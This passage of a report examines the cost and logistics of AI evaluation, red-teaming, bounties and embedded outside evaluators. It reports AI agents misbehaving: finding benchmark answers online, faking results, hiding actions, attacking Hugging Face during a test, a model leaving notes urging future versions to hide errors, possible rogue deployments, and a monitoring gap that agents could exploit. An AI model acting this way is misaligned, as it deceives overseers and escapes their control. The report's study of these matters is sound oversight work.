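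|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

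The usual token limits for the two software tests were already generous, which is probably the main reason their gains were small. HealthBench's limit was tiny, but raising it more than 600-fold barely improved scores. UK AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. All these results come from one fairly simple scaffold, and a better one might use the extra tokens more effectively.

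Testers can also split the same number of tokens among several shorter attempts and count a task as solved if any of them succeeds. Using ten attempts instead of one raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 63% to 65%. The newest models generally gained less from splitting the tokens, and some did better with a single long attempt.

A practical way to set the token limit is to plot success against tokens on a few tasks and see where the curve flattens. Irregular suggests also plotting the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. This cost starts high because few short attempts succeed, then falls, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to agents that are stuck. Testing is most economical at the lowest point, but a developer that wants to know whether a model can do something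 dangerous at all may have good reason to set the limit higher.

Longer attempts cost more, so a fixed budget covers fewer tasks. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) could afford only 14 tasks because it gave each agent five sessions per task and 100 million tokens per session, a total of 7 billion tokens per agent. It used graded scores, which carry more information than a pass or fail. With pass-or-fail scoring, 14 tasks would give a standard error of 13 percentage points.

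Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, gives a strong reason to test with 50 million tokens per attempt, even if few people would spend that much on a crime today. The price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year. At those rates, an attempt that costs $60 today would cost between about 7 cents and $7 in a year. An expensive test now shows what many more people will soon be able to afford. This matters especially for open-weight models, because the developer can't take them back when running them becomes cheap. Cottier doubted that prices would necessarily keep falling this fast, and the range is too wide for planning, but the argument holds even at the slowest rate.

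Evaluators can't count on the same fall in their bills, because they keep moving to newer models and longer tasks. If a million tokens cost a dollar, one attempt at a week-long task that takes a billion tokens costs $1,000, and five attempts at each of 50 such tasks cost $250,000. Cottier put the cost of thorough and timely testing at "perhaps on the order of millions of dollars per year". That was a rough guess made before the newest models, but it is compatible with this arithmetic.

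### Ways to cut the bill

The largest savings are on static benchmarks, in which a model answers fixed questions and uses no tools. HELM, a broad benchmark from Stanford, cost roughly $100,000 to run on 30 models in 2022. Hugging Face reports that researchers later found they could cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Another group reduced a test from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. These reductions work because most questions do little to distinguish one model from another.

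Agent tests have shrunk much less, by a factor of about 2 to 3.5. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents passed. Across eight benchmarks, this removed 44% to 70% of the tasks and largely preserved the rankings. If the remaining tasks cost as much as the average task, the leaderboard's $40,000 cost would fall to between $12,000 and $22,400.

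The method is less suitable for deciding whether a model is safe to release. It predicts which of two agents is better, but a developer with a danger threshold needs the actual score, and predictions of that became unreliable when the scaffold changed. The method also leaves out the tasks that hardly any earlier agent could do, where a new and dangerous ability would show first.

Evaluators can instead keep all the tasks and stop repeating them once the answer is clear. UK AISI has released a free program for this called optstop, which works with its Inspect framework. The program updates its estimate of the model's performance during the run and stops when the range of uncertainty is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking (AISI, *Optimal stopping*). Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested it in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten repeats. It would have saved 57%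 to 97% of the planned attempts and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points out of 100.

Those trials used question-and-answer and writing benchmarks, with far more attempts than most teams can afford to run in agent tests, and Pilditch warns that designs with fewer attempts will save less. The target was a 97% range no more than 5 percentage points wide, which takes nearly 1,900 independent attempts for a model that passes half its tasks. A suite of 71 tasks with five attempts each has 355, so the program could stop early only under its other rule, when the range has stopped shrinking.

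Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore treats the range as five times wider than it is and keeps testing for longer. None of the nine settings had a success rate that low, so Pilditch checked this safeguard separately. Cautious evaluators can first use a shadow mode, which runs the full test and only reports what stopping early would have saved.

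Evaluators could also save money by sharing detailed results. Hugging Face points out that a developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each run the same benchmark on the same model because earlier testers published only a final score. The Every Eval Ever project offers a common file format for detailed results, with tools that convert the output of Inspect and other frameworks. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests. It hosts the project's collection and so has an interest in it, but the claim is plausible for agent tests, where those methods save little.

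Sharing full transcripts works poorly for secret tests, because they often reveal the task and sometimes the answer. Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases in the leaderboard's runs in which agents found a benchmark's answers online, some of them on Hugging Face.

### Isolated computing environments

A model that only answers questions can be tested through its API. An agent that writes and runs code also needs a computer that testers can wipe afterwards. They usually provide a container (a walled-off part of a machine) or a virtual machine (a complete computer simulated in software).

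In PaperBench, each agent had a container with a graphics processor, internet access and a key to an OpenAI account holding $1,000. When the agent finished, the researchers copied its work to a fresh virtual machine and reran the code to distinguish real results from numbers the agent had typed in. Renting a graphics processor for the agent's 12 hours costs about $18 at Hugging Face's assumed rate, compared with $400 for tokens.

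Agents often need internet access to download software, but they can also use it to find the answers. Starace and colleagues banned certain websites without blocking them, searched the logs for violations and disqualified 10 of 646 runs. Enforcing a ban afterwards is not enough for cybersecurity tests, because agents have reached real systems during such tests. Cutting the connection is safer, but staff then have to supply everything the agent would otherwise download and check that it has no other way to get online.

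Building and maintaining all this takes engineers. Kapoor and colleagues wrote a system that starts, prepares and shuts down hundreds of virtual machines. This cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. Before that, setting up one benchmark could take a person a week. At $150 an hour, that is $6,000 per benchmark, or $54,000 for nine, which is more than the tokens for the entire leaderboard cost.

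The work continues after the system is running. Several of the leaderboard's scaffolds broke when OpenAI removed a setting from two of its models. Some companies replaced the model behind an address without notice, so an evaluator could run the same test twice and unknowingly test two different models. Longer attempts add to the work because a late fault can waste everything before it. McFadyen and colleagues had to rerun every attempt in which a single call to a model took more than 90 minutes.

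Public and charitable funding pays for much of the shared software. The British government funds Inspect through UK AISI, and the leaderboard had grants from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences and free API credits from OpenAI. Evaluators using these tools still have to connect their own tasks, install updates and make sure the isolation works. At $150 an hour, one engineer doing this full-time would cost about $300,000 a year, over seven times the leaderboard's token bill. A large developer can spread that cost over dozens of tests, while a small outside evaluator may have only a few.

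## What does external red-teaming need?

The tests described so far consist of tasks written in advance. External red-teamers look for failures that nobody at the developer thought to test for. Their time is probably the largest cost, and developers publish very little about what they pay for it.

### A campaign from start to finish

The developer first decides which harms the testers should look for. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's own staff set the first priorities because they have seen the early test results. Ideally, they also write down what might go wrong in each area, who might cause the harm and who would suffer from it. The outside testers then narrow or widen these priorities.

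The harms being tested for largely determine whom to recruit. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act on its own. For its image generator DALL-E 3, it focused more on misinformation and bias in pictures.

External red-teaming also needs contracts. Developers ask testers of an unreleased model to sign non-disclosure agreements because the testers see trade secrets and may discover ways to misuse the model. OpenAI said in a 2025 survey of developers by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, that testers need its approval to publish results from the red-teaming period. Ahmad and colleagues add that early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.

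The developer also has to choose which version of the model to give the red-teamers. An early copy without safeguards shows what the model can do, but later training may make the findings obsolete. Testing the finished product leaves less time to fix problems, though it is closer to what users will get.

Testers also need instructions, and the wording can change what they find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and then ran an experiment with an automated attacker. They turned five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and tried 100 attacks from each version on five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When the instructions contained examples, 21.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. Defining the harm seemed to make attacks less successful, with 15.1%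 succeeding when the instructions included a definition and 18.7% when they didn't.

The examples and definitions came with the original five texts, so other differences between those texts may explain part of the gap. People may also respond differently from a model. But this experiment is a good reason for a developer to try two versions of its instructions on a few testers, which costs almost nothing.

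While probing the model, testers record each exchange, the type of harm, how serious they think it is and why. The developer's staff then rank the findings. If a finding isn't covered by any existing rule, staff have to decide whether to write a new one or accept the behaviour. Engineers fix what they can, turn the records into automated tests and run those on the repaired model.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a campaign of this kind for a model that can hold spoken conversations. The campaign lasted from early March to late June 2024 and involved more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries. Ten people tested early versions in the first of four phases, 30 took part in the second, and 65 in each of the last two. In the final phase, they used the model in a phone app, as customers would.

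The testers found that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. OpenAI trained the model to keep to a few preset voices and added a classifier that ends the conversation if the voice changes. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful change of voice. The company also reused the testers' recordings to check how the model handled different accents.

The system card for GPT-6 Astra (2026) describes a similar cycle with more automation. People inside and outside the company looked for jailbreaks, and OpenAI also ran new attacks with its latest automated red-teaming systems. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose these tests itself, so the results are better evidence about the kinds of attack it already knew than about new ones.

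### Where the attackers come from

Developers can invite individual experts, hire a specialist firm, open the model to a contest or bounty, or use other models to attack it. Many combine these methods. The table shows what is known about the people, time and pay involved.

| Form | People | Time | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited experts | More than 100 for GPT-4o | Nearly four months, in four phases | Rarely published |
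| Specialist firms | Six in one tester's team | Set by contract | Rarely published |
| Contests and bounties | Anyone, or approved applicants | From one short task to several months | Often only for success; up to $50,000 in OpenAI's biology bounty |
| Automated red-teaming | A few researchers | Until an attack works or the budget runs out | Computing time and researchers' wages |

Confidentiality clauses in the contracts may help explain the gaps in the last column. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors, which require the terms to be kept confidential. OpenAI offers all these assessors payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

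GPT-4o's four red-teaming phases had 170 places in total, so some people must have taken part more than once. If each place took ten hours at the $150 an hour used earlier for skilled work, the testers' time would have cost roughly $255,000. The ten hours are a guess, and each extra hour per place would add $25,500.

Experts are useful because they can recognise faults that other people would miss. For example, GPT-4o sometimes spoke foreign languages with a non-native accent, which an engineer who knew only English would have had trouble noticing. But even a large group leaves most combinations of subject and language untested. The testers listed 26 fields of expertise, which with 45 languages makes 1,170 combinations. If 100 testers had each covered two fields in two languages, they could have tried at most 400 of these, about a third, and fewer if their work overlapped. A safeguard that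 a chemist has tested thoroughly in English may still fail in another language.

Ahmad and colleagues expect this form of red-teaming to become harder. As models improve, testers need more knowledge to judge whether an answer is dangerous, so fewer people are suitable. Those who are may also have to work longer to find any jailbreak.

A developer that hires a specialist firm does not have to recruit testers for every launch. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teamers, includes an outsourced tester who worked in a team of six, and in-house testers in teams of eight to ten. The engagements in Feffer and colleagues' review lasted from 30 minutes to two weeks. Six people employed full-time for two weeks would work 480 hours, which would cost $72,000 at $150 an hour before the firm's overheads and profit. A firm can bring tools and experience from earlier clients, but its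 staff may be generalists. The interview study, for example, lists the outsourced tester's field as "Depends".

Contests and crowdsourcing bring in many more people for much less time each. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six publicly reported exercises. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers reported red-teaming for six or seven months before release. With so little time, crowdworkers tended to stick to harms that were easy to provoke. Crowds are therefore useful for showing how often ordinary people can make a model misbehave, but they are poor at finding rare failures that take a week's work to uncover.

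A bounty can attract people willing to do that work, because it pays for results. In April 2026 OpenAI announced one limited to finding a single reusable jailbreak that could defeat GPT-5.5's safeguards on all five parts of a biology challenge. People could enter by invitation or application, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success.

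The reward limits how much effort a developer can expect. Suppose a tester could earn *w* an hour elsewhere and has a chance *q* of winning a prize *P*. Working on the bounty makes financial sense for at most

hours = *q* × *P* / *w*

For someone with a one-in-ten chance of winning who values their time at $150 an hour, the original $25,000 prize would justify about 17 hours of work, and $50,000 about 33. Some people will work longer out of curiosity or for their reputation. If nobody claims the prize, the safeguards may be strong, or few skilled people may have tried for long. Knowing how many people took part and how many hours they spent would help show which explanation is right.

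Developers also use bounties against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) covers external red-teaming and a live bug bounty for such attacks.

Automated red-teaming is the cheapest way to make many attacks. Feffer and colleagues' 2026 review covered 228 exercises and methods, 190 of them automated. The attacking model in their own experiment produced 22,500 attacks and was small enough to run on a single graphics processor.

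After setting aside faulty responses, the researchers had 20,812 left. At two minutes each, people would have needed nearly 700 hours to read them, which would have cost about $104,000 at $150 an hour, so the researchers had another model mark them. The success rates therefore depend on that model's judgement.

Automation seems to have replaced much of the repetitive searching. OpenAI used intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks and improve GPT-5.6's safeguards against them. People still decide which harms to look for, write the instructions and check the answers that a model can't mark reliably. They also supply material for the automation. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 generate many more requests like those human testers had written. An automated search can thoroughly explore variations on a known problem and still miss a problem that its instructions and examples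 don't cover.

### Legal protection for testers

Researchers who test a model without an invitation may break the developer's terms of service, even if they mean to report what they find. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 proposal, warns that some researchers avoid such work, or avoid publishing it, for fear of losing their accounts or facing legal action. The proposal came from researchers who had worked on the safety, privacy and trustworthiness of generative models.

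They asked major developers for a legal commitment to protect good-faith safety research in the public interest from legal reprisal, and a technical commitment to protect the researchers from account suspensions. They considered the access programmes that some developers already ran for researchers inadequate, because the programmes admitted too narrow a group, provided too little money and left the research dependent on the company's interests.

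A safe harbour would cost less than a large campaign, but the developer would still have to pay staff to register researchers, review disputed suspensions and deal with people who claim protection dishonestly. These checks are needed because a researcher testing a safeguard and a criminal trying to get round it can send exactly the same requests. Those who proposed the safe harbour believe that developers can offer it without making misuse worse. That is plausible if researchers identify themselves in advance, though some will not want to tell a company that they are about to criticise it.

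The problem remained in November 2026. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models in the instructions experiment and got no reply, so they left those models out. They used open-weight models whose licences allow such tests and one closed model family they were authorised to access. If other researchers make the same choice, the public will learn more about weaknesses in models that anyone can download than in the most widely used commercial ones.

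Little public evidence suggests that any major developer has made both commitments in full. Bounties come closest, since they give people permission to attack a model. But OpenAI selects the participants in its biology bounty, limits them to one kind of failure and requires them to keep their findings confidential. The bounty doesn't protect someone who wants to investigate, say, how a chatbot responds to teenagers and publish the results.

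### Pay and psychological support

Some red-teamers spend their working hours getting a model to produce racist abuse, descriptions of violence or encouragement to self-harm. In 2024 *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* noted that there was little empirical research on how this affects them.

Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, have since measured the effects on 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, who often face prejudice from employers and others. Each participant had 45 minutes to get a chatbot to express that prejudice. Together they made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful. Many drew on their own lives. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some areas wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and used this to reveal a bias that an outsider might not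 have thought to look for.

The participants' distress and negative feelings rose considerably during the task, and afterwards they believed others saw their group less favourably than they had thought before. Their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Yet 14 wanted more time for the task, and participants said that protecting others from biased AI gave them a sense of purpose.

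The study had no comparison group, and because it measured people immediately after testing, it can't show how long the distress lasts. No participant reported lasting distress to the researchers, who had offered contact details for free counselling for a week. Even so, a quarter of the group needed attention after less than an hour of testing, which is a strong reason to have support ready before a campaign begins.

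The study also reports pay more fully than most. Each participant received $38 for a session of 120 to 150 minutes, or about $15 to $19 an hour. Pay for the whole group totaled $760, or roughly $15 per successful attempt. Participants spent less than two-fifths of the paid time red-teaming. The rest went to training, a break with a guided meditation, a debriefing, and surveys and interviews that a commercial campaign could leave out.

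The $760 does not cover the people who made the study safer. The researchers worked with a counselling psychologist, and staff trained in counselling watched for signs of distress. They also screened the 117 people who had expressed interest and excluded seven who showed symptoms of trauma. Screening like this protects people, but it may also remove some of those who know most about the harm being studied.

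*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares red-teamers with content moderators, who review disturbing posts for social media companies. Moderators mostly look at what others have made, whereas red-teamers have to play the abuser and help produce the material. The paper cites research in which red-teamers reported guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts, but also an Anthropic study whose testers felt positive about the work. Much of its case for lasting damage relies on comparisons with groups such as soldiers and slaughterhouse workers, whose work is clearly different from red-teaming.

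Pendse and colleagues' argument about working conditions is harder to dismiss. Many red-teamers are not full employees and may have no health benefits, and confidentiality agreements can stop them from talking about what they have seen. Pendse and colleagues argue that employers should treat these conditions as a workplace safety issue. Ahmad and colleagues accept part of the employer's responsibility for OpenAI's campaigns, and call for mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent.

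It is less clear who is responsible for warning workers of the risks when a developer recruits through a crowdwork platform. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) drew on sessions with 15 task designers, 11 workers and 3 platform representatives, and found that the three groups had different expectations about how to give these warnings. If a developer leaves them to the platform, there may be no budget for them.

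Support can cost little compared with the testing. One hour of counselling for each of 100 testers, at $150 an hour, would cost $15,000, about 6% of the rough estimate for GPT-4o. Support may also help retain experienced people. *AURA* (2024), a study of people who handle harmful content for AI companies, stresses that the necessary expertise takes time to acquire, and recommends help with tools, recruitment and retention as well as wellbeing. Support is still needed when attacks are automated. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed some of their automated attacks by hand.

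### The charge of "security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues wrote in 2024 that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every possible risk "verges on security theater", a display that reassures people without making them much safer. They were responding to policies such as the US executive order of 2023, which mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify who should do it, what they should look for or what should happen afterwards.

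Their six cases gave this some support. Most had broad aims, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, and no stated criteria for success. Only half of the reports included specific examples of the testers' findings, and none gave the full cost. Testers found problems in every exercise, but no developer withheld its model as a result, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the fixes had worked.

The criticism is narrower than the phrase suggests. Feffer and colleagues acknowledged that companies might be doing effective work in private. In all six cases, they found that red-teaming exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which is evidence against the idea that the testing itself is only for show.

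Ahmad and colleagues cite the criticism and thank Feffer for advice, and their paper is partly a reply. They agree that red-teaming can't assess every risk and say that it needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold developers to account. They also describe what happened after some campaigns. For example, when testers got past DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit images, OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. Their only comment on cost is that the work is "resource intensive".

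Microsoft's response, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), draws on experience with more than 100 products. It treats doubts about current practice as healthy and recommends imitating real attacks on a complete product instead of relying on tests of the model alone. This would make the scope of an exercise easier to state, because a product has particular users and connections to other software. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) goes further and argues that most efforts concentrate on technical flaws in models, when they should question whether the whole plan is sound. Neither paper addresses the complaint about reporting.

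That complaint still applies. Feffer and colleagues' 2026 review found reports that mention red-teaming without describing the instructions at all. In their experiment, changing the harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model (1.31). A low number of successful attacks may therefore reflect the instructions as much as the safeguards.

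Developers also count successes in different ways. VentureBeat compared the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and found that Anthropic gave results for campaigns of 200 attempts, in which an automated attacker learns as it goes, and that the two companies' figures were hard to compare. The number of attempts makes an enormous difference. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

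1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

A safeguard that fails 1% of the time looks excellent when testers try only once. Over 200 attempts, it would have about an 87% chance of failing at least once, and probably a higher chance against an attacker that learns from failed attempts.

Better reporting would cost far less than more testing. Feffer and colleagues proposed in 2024 that every red-teaming report should at least give the resources used, whether the exercise met its goals, what the developer changed as a result and what other tests it ran. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o campaign covers much of this, including the number of testers in each phase and several changes that followed, but leaves out the hours worked and the money spent. Developers could add those two figures without revealing anything useful to an attacker, and smaller companies could use them to work out whether they can afford a similar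 campaign.

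## What access, time and security do outside evaluators need?

An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests a developer's model without being owned or run by the developer. It can hire specialists and rent processors itself, but only the developer can give it early access to the model and enough time to study it.

### Days instead of weeks

In July 2026, some testers told Axios that they used to have weeks to study a model before its release but now had days. Testers often had to share one connection to the model, and the developer limited how much they could send through it.

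Such a limit matters because the newest tests use so many tokens. The minimum time for a test is

days = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt / tokens allowed per day

A suite of 71 cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, could use 17.75 billion tokens. If the developer set a hypothetical limit of 2 million tokens a minute, or 2.88 billion a day, using that many would take just over six days, or more than 18 if three testers shared the limit equally. An evaluator with only three days would have to drop tasks, make fewer attempts or allow fewer tokens per attempt, and would risk underestimating the model as a result.

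METR also complained in 2025 that it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*, METR expected that more elicitation would have raised the models' scores. OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the windows are short and the connections limited because the arrangement is voluntary. Developers don't have to give anyone access, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) similarly describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and the companies they assess.

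Giving evaluators more time before release would solve only part of the problem. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people who run them, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal testing. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. To catch such behaviour, evaluators have to start well before the last few weeks, and they need more than a connection to the finished model.

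### What each level of access can show

Anyone with an account can test the model that customers use, which shows what an ordinary user can get from it with its safeguards in place. But if the model refuses to explain how to grow a virus, the evaluator can't tell whether the model can't explain it or the safeguards blocked the answer. The difference matters because someone may find a new jailbreak the next day that gets past the safeguards.

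A version without safeguards largely removes this ambiguity. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial and OpenAI's decoy test of GPT-5.6 Sol both used such versions, so their results are closer to the worst case, in which a criminal gets past the safeguards or steals the weights. An evaluator who has to judge the safeguards as well also needs the version with them.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer (the chain of thought), and developers often hide the full text from customers. An evaluator who can read it may see that a model recognised a test or planned to cheat. In OpenAI's decoy test, for example, an evaluator could check GPT-6 Astra's reasoning for signs that it had spotted the decoys. Innocent-looking reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model can act on considerations it never writes down.

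Developers also save checkpoints during training, and OpenAI has let outsiders test some early ones since GPT-4. Apollo Research argues that evaluators need a much fuller record to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. A model that has learned to behave well when watched could pass every test of its final version. Apollo therefore proposes a "training-run assessment" that covers intermediate checkpoints, the model's attempts at its training tasks, the rewards it received and the developer's response to any warning signs. With these, an evaluator can see when a behaviour first appeared and whether training rewarded it.

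OpenAI has published an example of what such records can contain. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator with access only to the released model would have been unlikely to find them.

Internal records, such as monitoring logs, incident reports and descriptions of how staff use AI agents, show what models have done in real work. They can help evaluators judge whether test results hold outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that this is very hard to know. But logs contain only what the developer chose to record, and many hold customers' data, which the developer has good reason to keep private.

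Evaluators can learn from interviews with staff which logs are missing. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An employee's recollection is weak evidence by itself, so evaluators still need documents or experiments to confirm it. It mainly helps them decide where to look, which can save a lot of time when a company has more records than a small team could read.

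### Four developers and one report

METR used several of these kinds of access in early 2026 to study the AI agents that developers use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. Each company also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the models were improving. METR also drew on a separate red-teaming exercise inside Anthropic, which an Anthropic employee had initiated.

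METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but lacked the means to make them highly robust against security and monitoring. METR could not have assessed that robustness from the public versions of the models, because it depends on each company's internal defences. METR's report also documents 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

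The assessment window lasted four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March. METR then wrote a private report for each developer. After the developers decided which unpublished information could be made public, METR wrote the public report and sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date. The report came out in May, about two months after the window closed. An evaluator that had budgeted only for the four weeks would have had no money for those two months. The executive summary doesn't give the duration or cost of the contracts, testing or redaction. The process also took work from the developers, whose employees METR thanks for "substantial effort" on a process that had no template.

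METR made several concessions to get this access. Until a developer approved the use of its information, it could leave without public notice. Developers could remove or anonymise unpublished information about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided obvious comparisons between the companies.

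METR stands by its conclusions and says that the removed material was not important to them, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers have to trust its judgement on this. Silent exits are harder to allow for, because a developer with embarrassing results could have left without anyone outside knowing, so the companies that remained may look better than the industry as a whole. One reader commented beneath the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which fairly describes the terms.

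Still, METR had more freedom than before. Some earlier agreements had required a company to approve its reports, but the four developers in this exercise had no right to approve the public report. The exercise also covered a period of time rather than a particular launch, so no release date cut the testing short. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

### Working inside the developer

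In embedded evaluation, outside evaluators work inside the developer with access to internal models, records or staff. OpenAI tried this on a small scale in the summer of 2026, when two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices. They had two days at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). At eight hours a day, that is 144 person-hours on site. There was so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong or overconfident, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three.

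In a second, narrower exercise, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, from 21 July to 11 August. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Outsiders could hardly have found this through the public interface. If both researchers worked every weekday, they spent 256 hours, which would cost only about $38,000 at the $150 an hour used earlier for skilled work.

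OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary from METR and Redwood. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators in an essay on the 12th, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of organisations control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Later that month, six AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge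 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations set out what they thought such promises should mean in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. It has five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. Developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
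- Each developer should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and be able to speak to the company's board. The developer may remove material only for a limited time and to protect certain interests, such as security and customers' privacy.
- Evaluators should have protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report.
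- Evaluators should have "access equivalent to that of their own highly privileged employees", apart from customers' and other third parties' sensitive data.

Evaluators also set rules for themselves. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it, and shares sensitive information with as few people as practical. Large organisations can follow these rules easily, but a small one that excludes two specialists may have nobody left who can do the work.

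### Six people at Anthropic, six at OpenAI

On the day of the open letter, Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture's independence is doubtful by the letter's standard, because the two companies had announced a joint business group in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

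In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers work laptops, office space and access to its internal tools. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes this as the highest of three levels of access, which only METR has so far. At the lowest level, organisations such as SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

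OpenAI announced its agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo's public terms are the most detailed. Its team will look for evidence on four claims, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes in full: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

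| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six |
| Length | Not reported | Four months |
| Systems and records | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Code, data, training results and checkpoints for agreed claims, models and periods |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
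| What the developer may ask to remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
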